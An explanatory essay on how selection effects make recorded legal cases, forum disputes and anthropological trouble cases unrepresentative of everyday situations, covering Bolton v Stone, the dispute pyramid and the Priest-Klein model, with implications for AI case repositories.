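# Why recorded hard cases are unrepresentative of everyday situations, and what AI systems trained on them misjudge

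## What is a selection effect, and in what ways can recorded cases be unrepresentative?

A selection effect is a distortion in a body of evidence that comes from how people gathered it. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* takes an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, has learned nothing about smaller fish if the net lets them through. Written records of human conduct are selected too. Court judgments, posts on advice forums and philosophers' dilemmas exist because somebody found a situation disputed, dramatic or puzzling enough to write down. Lawyers, readers and now developers of AI systems draw lessons from these records and apply them to much plainer situations, where the lessons can be wrong even if every verdict in the record is right.

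Sometime in the 1940s, a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club in Manchester hit a ball over the fence and into a neighbour's yard. Nobody recorded it. On 9 August 1947, another ball cleared the fence and struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. She sued, and the case went through three courts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that the club had not been negligent. The judgment became one of the best-known in English accident law.

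The forgotten balls mattered because the court needed to know how often balls left the ground, and no one had kept count. Lord Porter, one of the judges, asked whether a bare possibility of injury makes conduct negligent or whether the law requires some greater probability. A neighbour recalled five or six balls hitting his house or landing in his yard over the last few years, evidence that Lord Porter found quite vague. Two members with more than thirty years at the club thought Miss Stone's ball altogether exceptional. Lord Porter put the proven total at six in 38 years. These rough figures were recorded only because one ball hurt someone who went to court.

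### Recorded cases, routine situations and hard cases

A *recorded case* is a situation that somebody wrote down with a verdict or a discussion, so that others can study it or use it to train an AI system. A *routine situation* is an everyday one that people normally settle without dispute and leaves no record. The *recording probability* of a kind of situation is the chance that a situation of that kind becomes a recorded case. A *base rate* is how common something, such as wrongdoing, is among all situations, recorded or not.

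People use "hard case" for several properties that need not occur together. A *close* case is one whose facts lie near the line at which the verdict changes. Driving 71 miles an hour under a limit of 70 is a close case, but people who trust the speedometer won't disagree about the verdict. A *contested* case divides the people who judge it. Whether an airline passenger may recline the seat during a meal is contested, yet many people on each side think the answer is obvious. A *dramatic* case has unusually high stakes or open conflict. A murder with a confession and ten witnesses is dramatic but neither close nor contested.

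*Bolton v Stone* was contested and close. The trial judge found for the club, but the Court of Appeal awarded Miss Stone £104 by a majority, as a newspaper reported in November 1949 under the headline *Six Hit in Cricket Causes Litigation; May Go to the Lords*. Of the nine judges who heard the case at its three stages, seven sided with the club and two with her. Lord Porter said only that he could not call the trial judge's conclusion unwarranted. The case involved little drama apart from the lawsuit.

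Each of these properties can make a case more likely to be recorded, and different records favour different ones. Newspapers select for drama, while a philosopher may construct a dilemma to divide opinion. In law, the classic account is George Priest and Benjamin Klein's model of which disputes settle. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the model's enduring point is that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes.

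### The selection formula

Arratia and Goldstein (2010), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, introduce size bias with a cafeteria survey. Interviewers ask 100 students how many people sat at their lunch table. Twenty say they ate alone, thirty sat in pairs, thirty in threes and twenty in fours. The students who ate alone took up 20 tables, the pairs 15, the threes 10 and the fours 5, so 40 percent of the 50 tables had one person, although only 20 percent of the students ate alone. A table of four has four occupants who can report it, so it appears in the answers four times as often as a table of one.

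The same reasoning works for any record. The share of a kind of situation among recorded cases equals its true share, times its recording probability, divided by the average recording probability across all situations. In symbols, let $p_k$ be the true share of kind $k$ and $r_k$ its recording probability. Its share $q_k$ among recorded cases is then

$$q_k = \frac{p_k \, r_k}{\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j \, r_j .$$

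Among $N$ situations, $N p_k$ are of kind $k$, and on average $N p_k r_k$ of those leave a record. All kinds together leave an average of $N \bar r$ records. Dividing the number of records of kind $k$ by this total cancels $N$ and gives the formula. In the cafeteria, the number of people at a table replaces the recording probability. The average is 2, so the tables for one make up 0.4 × 1 / 2 = 20 percent of the answers, which is what the students reported.

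Statisticians describe selection effects in general terms with "weighted distributions". In *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026) trace these to Ronald Fisher in 1934 and to a unified treatment by C. R. Rao in 1965, and propose a test for whether a sample has been filtered in this way. They find the test's thresholds by simulating samples from a Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves, so the test depends on an assumption about the shape of the unfiltered data. People who collect court cases or moral quarrels have no such curve to assume, so they can't easily detect the filter from the records alone and have to look at unrecorded situations to learn what it did.

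Because the formula divides by the average, only the ratios between recording probabilities matter. Halving every probability halves the size of the archive but leaves its composition the same. A bigger archive from the same source is therefore no more representative than a small one. In 1936, for example, the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, forecast that Alf Landon would comfortably beat Franklin Roosevelt. It had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, and the poor, who favoured Roosevelt, often had neither a phone nor a car. The pollster George Gallup correctly predicted Roosevelt's win with a sample one thousandth the size.

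Situations that are never recorded are a worse problem than those that are rarely recorded, because reweighting the records cannot correct for their absence. Arratia and Goldstein point out that a surveyor who dials random numbers to ask how many telephone lines each home has will never reach a home with none.

### A worked example

These invented numbers show how much recorded cases can differ from the population they come from. Suppose that out of 10,000 situations, 9,500 are quiet and 500 are disputed. Of the quiet situations, 1 percent involve wrongdoing and 0.1 percent leave a record. Of the disputed ones, 50 percent involve wrongdoing and 20 percent leave a record. Suppose also that, within each group, wrongdoing doesn't affect the chance of a record. The table gives expected numbers, which is why some are fractions.

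| | Situations | With wrongdoing | Recorded | Recorded, with wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 9,500 | 95 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| Disputed | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 345 | 109.5 | 50.095 |

Wrongdoing occurs in 345 of 10,000 situations, or 3.45 percent, but in 50.095 of 109.5 recorded cases, or about 46 percent. Someone who took the record for a fair sample would overestimate wrongdoing about thirteenfold. The error arises because disputed situations, which are 5 percent of the total, make up about 91 percent of the record. They have a 20 percent chance of being recorded, compared with an average of 1.095 percent, so the formula gives their share of the record as 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.01095.

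The record also leaves out most undisputed wrongs. They make up 95 of the 345 wrongs in the population, more than a quarter, but only about one in 500 of the recorded wrongs. A person who studied only the record would therefore think wrongdoing far more common than it is, yet would hardly ever see an undisputed case of it. Among situations without wrongdoing, fewer than 3 percent are disputed in the population, compared with 84 percent in the record.

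The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two recording probabilities, which is 200 to 1 here. If disputes left a record only 1 percent of the time, the ratio would be 10 to 1, and the rate of wrongdoing among recorded cases would fall to about 18 percent, still five times the base rate.

### Three distortions

The example contains three distortions that mislead in different ways. Machine learning has names for closely related versions of all three, although Lemberger and Panico (2020) warn in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* that the field has no agreed vocabulary.

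One distortion is in *which kinds of situation appear*. Disputes make up 5 percent of situations but 91 percent of recorded cases. This is called covariate shift, which means that the features of the examples change while the relation between features and verdict stays the same. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) illustrates it with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square meets mostly people who live in the crowded centre and truthfully say yes, and misses those further out who would say no. In the same way, a quiet situation in the invented archive is still wrongful 1 percent of the time, and anyone who could tell quiet situations from disputed ones could in principle learn this rate from the archive. In practice the archive holds only nine or ten quiet cases, probably none of them wrongful, which is very little to learn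 from.

Recorded cases can also be unrepresentative in how often each verdict appears. In the example, the rise from 3.45 to 46 percent is a by-product of the surplus of disputes, but such a rise can also happen directly, when somebody chooses cases by their outcome. A complaints office might handle 10,000 complaints, uphold 345, and keep the file on every upheld complaint but on only one in 28 of the dismissed ones. Half of its files will then show wrongdoing, even though the files of each kind are representative of that kind. Lemberger and Panico call this prior shift. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) puts covariate shift and prior shift into one model, in which each observation's chance of selection has a part that depends on its features and a part that depends on its outcome. The model reduces to covariate shift when the outcome part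 is constant and to prior shift when the feature part is constant.

The hardest distortion to notice is in the verdict attached to a given description. It arises when the chance of a case being recorded depends on something that is relevant to the verdict but missing from the description. Suppose the description "she returned her neighbour's ladder a week late" fits quiet and disputed situations equally well and does not mention whether the neighbours quarrelled. Of all the situations that fit this description, 3.45 percent involve wrongdoing, compared with about 46 percent of the recorded ones. Even if every verdict is correct, someone learning from the record would conclude that returning a ladder late is wrong nearly half the time. The nearest technical term is concept shift, in which the relationship between the features and the verdict differs between the two populations.

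Choosing cases by verdict, as the complaints office does, also changes how often each verdict applies to cases with a given description. That error can be corrected using only the rates of wrongdoing in the files and in the population. Those two rates are not enough when recording depends on a hidden circumstance, because the size of the error then varies from one description to the next with how often the circumstance is present.

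*Bolton v Stone* shows how such a circumstance can be left out of the usual summary of a case. Law books cite it for the proposition that a cricket club was not negligent in failing to do more to stop the ball. Lunney (2003) points out in *Six and out?* that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance. He argues that an insured club might well have lost, and notes that this remains the only reported case in which a cricket club escaped liability in such circumstances. If insurers also tend to pay small claims of this sort and uninsured clubs tend to fight them, the absence of insurance would affect both which disputes reach the law reports and how they are decided. A reader who knew only about the fence and the ball would then learn the wrong lesson for most clubs.

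### Why AI developers use recorded cases

These distortions matter for AI because some researchers want to guide AI systems by cases. A *case repository* is a curated set of cases with judgments, which developers use to guide or test a system. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed using one to complement a list of principles, arguing that high-level rules alone cannot settle the details of everyday situations in which values conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the attraction as "alignment by detailed example". It is hard to predict how a model will apply an abstract principle to a new situation, but a set of cases with common features might lead it to extrapolate from those features, much as lawyers reason from precedent.

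Recorded cases are also convenient for developers, because someone has already described the situation and often judged it. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), for example, people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Developers who want descriptions and judgments of routine situations have to collect them themselves.

In a trial run on the topic of legal advice, Feng and colleagues started with 33 "seed" cases, many of them questions posted to the forum r/legaladvice. A language model, GPT-4, then wrote variations on the seeds by altering one detail at a time. One seed came from the owner of a mobile-game company that sells the data of its millions of American users. The three variations that the researchers print change how advertisers handle data, but the asker still runs a large game company that sells its users' data.

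## How does an everyday grievance become a recorded legal case?

Anyone can post a question on r/legaladvice in a few minutes, but a court judgment takes much longer, and most grievances never get that far. Someone has to notice an injury, hold another person responsible, complain, be refused and go to court. A judge then has to decide the case and write down reasons, and someone has to publish them. The probability that a grievance is recorded is the product of its chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones.

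### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the early part of this process into three steps. *Naming* means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and they named the harm when they came to see this as a disease. *Blaming* means holding somebody at fault for the harm, as when a sick worker blames his employer. *Claiming* means complaining to the person or company held responsible and asking for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects any part of it, and a long delay or a compromise offer counts as rejection.

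At the naming step, injuries drop out when victims never notice them or regard them as normal. These are the hardest to count, because a researcher who asks people about their symptoms may make them notice an illness they had ignored. At the blaming step, harms drop out when people attribute them to bad luck or to themselves. At the claiming step, grievances drop out when people share them with friends but never raise them with whoever caused them. Felstiner and colleagues hold that most of the attrition happens at these early steps, and that social position as well as personality affects who gets through.

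A recorded case can also change these earlier steps for other people. In Chicago, a woman described on television how she had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories, few of which would have appeared in any record before the broadcast.

### The dispute pyramid

Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured the steps from grievance to lawsuit. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen households in each of five American federal court districts. They asked whether anyone in the household had had any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years, generally with at least $1,000 at stake, and what the household had done about it. About 40 percent of households reported at least one grievance.

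The table shows how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each stage. Torts here are mainly car accidents and other injuries or damage to property. Post-divorce problems include disputes over alimony, child support and visitation.

| | All types | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
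| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Overall, one grievance in twenty led to a court filing, but the rate varied by type of grievance, so court records distort the mix of problems people have. Fourteen percent of households reported discrimination. Post-divorce grievances were much rarer, since only 24 percent of households had a divorced member and 10.9 percent of those reported a problem. If each of these households had one grievance, the survey's rates imply about 11 discrimination filings and 118 post-divorce filings for every 10,000 households. Discrimination grievances would be over five times as common as post-divorce ones but lead to about a tenth as many filings. Many of the post-divorce filings are also formalities, because changing alimony or visiting arrangements often requires a court order.

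Most discrimination grievances never become claims. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone refused a job may find it easier to keep looking than to fight for a place with an employer who didn't want them. They also suggest that people who complain may get a reputation as troublemakers even if they win, and that many people are unsure whether the law covers what happened to them. Those who had suffered discrimination before were less likely to claim, perhaps because they had learned that claiming did little good.

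Most tort grievances disappear one step later. Most victims make a claim, and about three quarters of those claims meet no resistance, largely because insurers handle them routinely. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, corrected a coding error that had swapped full and partial payments, and found that 95 percent of the undisputed tort claims were paid in full. The survey did not judge who was in the right, but a driver who plainly caused an accident and whose insurer pays for it will not appear in a court record. The dispute step therefore selects for contested cases and removes many of the clearest wrongs.

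Households with incomes above $30,000 were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a claim than those below $10,000, other things being equal. But household traits alone reduced errors in predicting who would claim by less than 3 percent, compared with 24 percent once the model also included the type of problem and whether the opponent was an organisation. Claims for larger sums were more likely to meet resistance.

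How lawyers charge also affects which disputes reach court. Claimants hired a lawyer in 58 percent of tort disputes, where American lawyers commonly work for a share of the winnings, and in 13 percent of discrimination disputes. Felstiner and colleagues write that lawyers often talk clients out of small consumer complaints, sometimes to avoid offending local businesses that might hire them. Only 11 percent of disputes in the survey led to a court filing.

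These counts probably understate the losses. They start from grievances, so they leave out every injury that nobody named or blamed on anyone, and they also leave out grievances still ongoing at the time of the interview. According to *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, people's memories are also likely to be worse for grievances they dropped. The survey excluded conflicts within a household and business problems, and its five districts were not a random sample of the country. The survey's great advantage is that it started with households. *Who Sues Their Doctors?* points out that most research on medical malpractice used closed legal cases and so could not examine why other patients decided not to complain or sue.

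Courts also change the disputes that reach them. Felstiner and colleagues discuss an example from mediator training in which a wife hits her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal with the attack, and the quarrel over the husband comes up again only in mediation. A written judgment in such a case would probably leave out the quarrel.

### After judgment

Most lawsuits end without a trial, usually because the parties settle. Many that a court does decide leave little for others to study. An American jury, for example, gives its verdict without reasons. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) compared federal trial court suits over employment discrimination that led to a published opinion with those that did not. About four in five had no published opinion, and the rest differed from them systematically.

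Higher courts also filter their own work. The American federal courts of appeals label more than 80 percent of their opinions "unpublished", which means they do not bind later courts. Under their rules, they generally publish only decisions that announce or change a rule or apply one to new kinds of facts. This favours close cases, because judges have nothing new to announce when a settled rule clearly covers the case. Online databases now carry many unpublished opinions, so the filter is weaker for a developer who collects everything than for one who relies on the official reports.

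The losing side usually appeals only if the chance of winning and the amount at stake justify the cost, so one-sided cases and small ones tend to end without an appeal. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, studied 8,038 civil trials in 46 large American counties and 549 concluded appeals, about 7 for every 100 trials. Appeal courts reversed 41.5 percent of the judgments that defendants appealed and 21.5 percent of those that plaintiffs appealed. Defendants may choose their appeals more carefully, or appeal judges may distrust juries that side with plaintiffs. Either way, appeal records are a poor guide to how ordinary trials end.

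Experience also helps at this stage. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurers, from people who go to court once. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims can settle those that might set a bad precedent and fight those it expects to win, while an injured person with a single claim has little reason to care about precedent. The stakes can therefore be much larger than the damages, as in *Bolton v Stone*, where the sum was small but the result mattered to every cricket club with a ground beside a road.

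Top courts pick most of their own cases. In its 2023 term the US Supreme Court received about 4,200 cases and heard argument in about 70. Its rules list disagreement among lower courts as a main reason for taking a case, so the justices look for contested questions. They also tend to take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong, and they reverse about two thirds of the decisions they review. Someone who read only their judgments would think that lower courts are usually mistaken, although the justices leave the great majority of lower-court decisions alone.

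### Trouble cases and trouble-less cases

Anthropologists faced a similar problem in societies without written law, where the researcher has to create the record. In 1933 E. Adamson Hoebel, a graduate student at Columbia University, wanted to study the law of the Plains Indians. His department doubted that they had any law or could state the norms they lived by. Twining (1973) recounts in *Law and Anthropology* that Karl Llewellyn, a professor at Columbia's law school, advised Hoebel to study actual disputes and how people settled them. The two later wrote *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), which relied heavily on oral accounts of events from many years earlier.

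Pospisil (1973), in *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law*, explains why Llewellyn and Hoebel studied law through disputes. A researcher can study the rules people state, how they ordinarily behave, or their "trouble cases", the disputes and their outcomes. Some societies state few rules, and a rule that nobody enforces isn't law in Llewellyn and Hoebel's sense. Ordinary behaviour shows what people do, which may differ from what they must do. A dispute shows which norm prevails when two people want incompatible things. Llewellyn and Hoebel therefore called trouble cases the "safest main road into the discovery of law".

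Disputes also give rise to some rules. Gluckman (1973), in *Limitations of the Case-Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, mentions a Cheyenne dispute over a borrowed horse, after which the tribe's Soldier Chiefs ruled that nobody could borrow a horse without permission. Someone who only watched people ask permission would not have learned where the rule came from.

Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, replied that disputes are a minority of what the law governs, and that some areas of life have hardly any. He did fieldwork among the Hera, a Shona people in what is now Zimbabwe, in an area where land was plentiful and people rarely quarrelled over it. Several groups of informants told him that a farmer who wanted his old fields back would always prevail over a newcomer, and he saw newcomers give way as a matter of course.

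In 1946 a dispute finally tested the point. A man whom Holleman calls M prepared to farm land that another man, N, had left eight to ten years earlier. N objected that he meant to return. The ward headman let M keep the land on the grounds that N had never told anyone of his plans. Months later, Holleman's assistant heard people at a beer party say that the headman had favoured M because N often caused trouble. Nobody had mentioned this at the hearing.

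Holleman found no other dispute on this point, so a researcher who relied on trouble cases would have recorded the opposite of the usual rule. Nobody raised N's reputation in the arguments, but it probably influenced the verdict, and a quarrelsome man is also more likely than most to end up in a dispute. Holleman wanted researchers to record "trouble-less" cases as well, such as marriages, transfers of land and loans of cattle that nobody contested. Headmen or family elders often attended these transactions and could have objected, so their silence was a kind of legal approval. He argued that where disputes are rare, researchers need these cases as a check on trouble cases.

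One land dispute is weak evidence for a general method, and Holleman admits that with more judgments on the same point he would have suspected something odd about this one. But some of the informants who had told him the usual rule also said afterwards that the verdict was right. The dispute may therefore have shown that under Hera law a man's standing with his neighbours can outweigh his claim to land, which ordinary transfers would never have revealed. Llewellyn and Hoebel also relied on disputes less heavily than some of their successors did. Twining notes that in *The Cheyenne Way* they cared more about how people handled conflict than about the details of particular rules, and Gluckman stresses that Hoebel always studied cases together with rules and everyday practice. Gluckman objected to later scholars who studied only disputes. He argued that most people follow the rules most of the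 time, but that breaches are more tempting to study.

Holleman has the stronger argument when the question is what people normally owe one another. A group of Zulu men once told him that a husband could sell his wife's goat without asking her. When he asked for an example, they answered that no man would do it, because he would be like a rogue stealing from his wife. Asking about ordinary practice corrected the rule they had stated. But a lack of open dispute doesn't always mean that people accept what happens to them. In Miller and Sarat's survey, seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never made a claim, and an observer who took their silence for agreement would have mistaken the treatment they objected to for an accepted norm.

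## Are the disputes that reach trial the close ones?

Most people whose claims meet resistance settle or give up. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that parties tend to settle when both can see who would win, and go to trial when the outcome is in doubt. If so, court judgments come mostly from close cases, and people who learn from them see few clear ones. Forty years of later work support the claim that tried disputes differ from settled ones, but the tried disputes are not always closer.

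### Priest and Klein's model

In the model, each dispute is a point, $y$, on a line. In an accident case, points further to the right represent more careless defendants. The decision standard, $y^*$, marks the least care that is not negligent. The plaintiff wins if $y$ is to the right of $y^*$, and the defendant wins if it is to the left. A court would always decide a given dispute the same way, so the only uncertainty is in the parties' minds.

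Both sides know the standard, but neither knows exactly where their dispute lies. Each makes an estimate that equals the true position plus an error:

$$y_p = y + \epsilon_p, \qquad y_d = y + \epsilon_d .$$

Here $y_p$ and $y_d$ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the true position. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, so neither side is biased. Each side knows $\sigma$ and calculates the probability that the true position lies to the right of the standard. $P_p$ is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and $P_d$ is the defendant's estimate of that same chance.

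The parties then compare a trial with a settlement. Let $J$ be the damages a court would award, $C$ the two sides' combined costs of a trial, and $S$ their combined costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept no less than the award she expects, minus her trial costs, plus her settlement costs. The defendant will pay no more than the award he expects to lose, plus his trial costs, minus his settlement costs. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no sum suits both, and they go to trial. This happens when

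$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J} .$$

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out this condition in the early 1970s. Priest and Klein added the line used to derive the two probabilities.

Suppose a court would award a winning plaintiff $100,000, and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. Then $C$ is $40,000, $S$ is $10,000 and $(C - S)/J$ is 0.3, so the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If she estimates it at 70 percent, she will accept $55,000 or more. A defendant who estimates it at 50 percent will pay up to $65,000, so the two can settle. A defendant who estimates it at 35 percent will pay at most $50,000, so they go to trial.

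If the award were $1 million and the costs stayed the same, a gap of 3 points would be enough for a trial. The model therefore predicts more trials in disputes over large sums, unless costs rise in proportion, so the cases that reach judgment are more dramatic as well as closer. Leandra Lederman found this pattern in American tax cases, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

### Why close disputes are harder to settle

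A disagreement about the facts matters most when the facts are close to the legal standard. If two drivers disagree about whether one of them was doing 80 or 90 miles an hour in a 30 zone, they have little reason to go to court over liability. The same difference could decide the case if one said 28 and the other 38.

The table shows this for parties whose estimates always differ by one standard deviation of error ($\sigma$). The last column is the left side of the condition for trial.

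| Plaintiff's estimate of the facts | Defendant's estimate of the facts | Plaintiff's chance of winning, by her estimate | By the defendant's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the standard | 1σ to the left | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| 1σ to the left | 2σ to the left | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| 2σ to the left | 3σ to the left | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

A plaintiff who places the facts exactly at the standard gives herself a 50 percent chance of winning. The defendant, who places them one standard deviation lower, gives her 16 percent. If parties go to trial only when their estimates differ by at least 30 points, these two go to trial. When both parties place the facts far from the standard on the same side, the same disagreement about the facts makes their estimates of her chances differ by only about 2 points. They settle because both can see who would win, whether the defendant is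 plainly liable or plainly not.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* suggests that Priest and Klein may have placed cases on a line because a model in which people estimate probabilities directly fails near 0 and 100 percent. Someone estimating a 95 percent chance with errors of ten points either way would sometimes arrive at 105 percent.

As the parties' errors shrink, only disputes close to the decision standard go to trial. A simplified example shows the effect on win rates. Suppose the positions of all disputes form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decision standard is at 1. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16 percent of cases. Now suppose the parties try only the disputes within a fixed distance of the standard and settle the rest.

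| Greatest distance from the standard at which disputes are tried | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 47.5% |

The win rate approaches 50 percent because disputes are spread almost evenly within a narrow band around the standard, so nearly as many fall on one side as on the other.

If a change in the law moves the standard to 0, where plaintiffs would win half of all disputes, their win rate at trial becomes 50 percent in every row. That is a rise of more than 20 points in the top row, enough for an observer to notice that the law had changed, but only 2.5 points in the bottom row, which would be easy to miss.

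### Five hypotheses

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* separates five hypotheses in Priest and Klein's article, which readers often confuse with one another.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status within the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial Selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-Percent Limit | As the parties predict outcomes more accurately, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50 percent | Proved, for equal stakes |
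| Fifty-Percent Bias | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties predict very accurately, otherwise only sometimes |
| Asymmetric Stakes | Plaintiffs win fewer than half of trials if defendants have more at stake, and more than half if plaintiffs do | Proved, for the limit |
| No Inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or about the people who decide cases | False in general |

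Priest and Klein argued from graphs and simulations. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, supplied the proofs. They kept the assumption that the parties settle whenever some sum would leave both better off, but allowed any spread of disputes along the line that is continuous, strictly positive and bounded. Continuity rules out a sudden jump in the number of disputes at the standard, which would leave unequal numbers on its two sides even within a narrow band. Strict positivity means that every stretch of the line, including the one around the standard, contains some disputes. The results hold whether or not the parties take the spread of disputes into account when they estimate their chances.

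The Fifty-Percent Bias Hypothesis can fail when the parties are less accurate. Suppose that half of all disputes involve blatant wrongs, and that in most of the others the defendant just meets the legal standard, because many defendants take only as much care as the law requires. Plaintiffs would win half of all disputes if every one were tried, but the trials come mainly from the second group, where plaintiffs lose.

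Unequal stakes change the condition for trial. A surgeon found liable may lose patients as well as money. If the surgeon stands to lose twice what the plaintiff would gain, the condition in the earlier example becomes $P_p - 2P_d > 0.3$. A plaintiff who puts her chances at 70 percent goes to trial only if the surgeon puts those chances below 20 percent, so the surgeon settles the doubtful cases and goes to trial in those she expects to win.

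If the No Inferences Hypothesis were true, researchers could learn nothing about a court's law from its win rates. Klerman and Lee showed in 2014 that it is generally false, both in Priest and Klein's own model and in its main rivals. Selection is only partial when many disputes go to trial, as in the top row of the table of win rates. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue had already found evidence against the hypothesis in employment discrimination suits. They expected weaker suits during recessions, when people who have lost a job are less likely to find another and more likely to sue. Win rates at trial fell during recessions, but under the hypothesis they would have stayed the same.

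### When one side knows more

One party to a dispute often knows more than the other, though Priest and Klein's model treats them as equally well informed. For example, a surgeon knows what happened during an operation, but the patient was asleep. In the early 1980s, Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk developed *screening models*, in which the less informed side makes an offer and the better informed side accepts or rejects it.

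A made-up example shows how private information can send one-sided disputes to trial. Damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. Half of the defendants know they have an 80 percent chance of losing at trial, and the other half know they have a 20 percent chance. The plaintiff can't tell which kind she faces. If she demands $30,000, all of them pay. If she demands $90,000, the defendants with poor defences pay and the others go to trial, where she gains an average of $10,000 after costs. The higher demand brings her $50,000 on average, so she makes it. She would win half of all disputes if every one went to trial, but she wins only 20 percent of those that do.

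Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that such a model can produce any win rate, depending on the mix of defendants. If the chances of losing in the example were 95 and 60 percent, the plaintiff would do best to demand $105,000, and she would win 60 percent of her trials. Keith Hylton had shown that the better informed side generally wins more often. The result is similar in *signalling models*, which Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde introduced. In these models the better informed side makes the offer, which reveals some of what it knows.

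Selection is strong in all these models, but it doesn't favour close disputes. The better informed side settles when its case is poor and goes to trial when its case is good, so its win rate rises towards 100 percent as trials become rarer. If each side knows something the other doesn't, close disputes can again predominate at trial. Klerman, Lee and Liu showed in 2018 that the Fifty-Percent Limit Hypothesis can hold in such a model under two common bargaining procedures.

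Game theorists have also objected that the parties in Priest and Klein's model never talk to each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Parties who shared their estimates honestly would therefore reach the same view of the case and settle. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear whether any bargaining procedure would get both sides to be honest, and that the theorem doesn't apply to people who start from different beliefs. Some litigants do seem to start out too hopeful. Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019) reports its economists' conclusion that unrealistic expectations make malpractice suits less likely to settle. This supports the idea that disagreement about the outcome causes trials, whichever model is right about the rest.

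### Comparing tried disputes with settled ones

The best test of selection would compare the merits of tried and settled disputes. Researchers can rarely do this, because settlements are usually confidential and no court has ruled on the merits. Three sets of records allow some comparison.

*When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello 2007) uses reviews of 1,452 closed claims from five malpractice insurers. Trained physicians read each file and judged whether the patient had been injured and, if so, whether medical error was the cause (described in Studdert 2006). Ten percent of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not. At those rates, if half of all claims involved errors, only 30 percent of trials would.

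Malpractice trials therefore over-represent doctors who did nothing wrong. This fits both a screening model in which doctors know more than patients and Priest and Klein's model if doctors have more at stake, so it doesn't show which model is right. When reviewers thought it was a close call whether an error had occurred, insurers were more likely to pay claims that seemed to lack merit, and people whose claims had merit were more likely to get nothing.

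The second set of records comes from thirteenth-century England, where victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime themselves and could settle with the accused for money. After 1239 judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the parties had settled. The jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already, so they could give a verdict without the prosecutor's help. People went on settling partly because the policy was new and nobody had announced it.

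In 1247, for example, a jury in Bedfordshire heard that a man named John had confronted Ivo Quarel and his companions for fishing without permission. Ivo hit him on the head with a hatchet. The men carried John to Ivo's house, put a blanket and some linen on him and handed him over as a thief. John later settled with them and told the court that he didn't want to prosecute. The jury reported what had happened anyway, and Ivo promised the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

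Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* collects 240 cases from 1239 to 1263 whose records show both the verdict and how the prosecution ended. Juries could also find someone partly guilty, for instance of a beating but not of a theft.

| | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor dropped the case | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
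| Parties settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Prosecutor went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reverses the 82 and 37 percent figures, although Klerman co-wrote it. In his original figures, the guilty tended to settle, prosecutors tended to drop cases against the innocent, and the cases that went to trial involved a mixture of guilty and innocent defendants.

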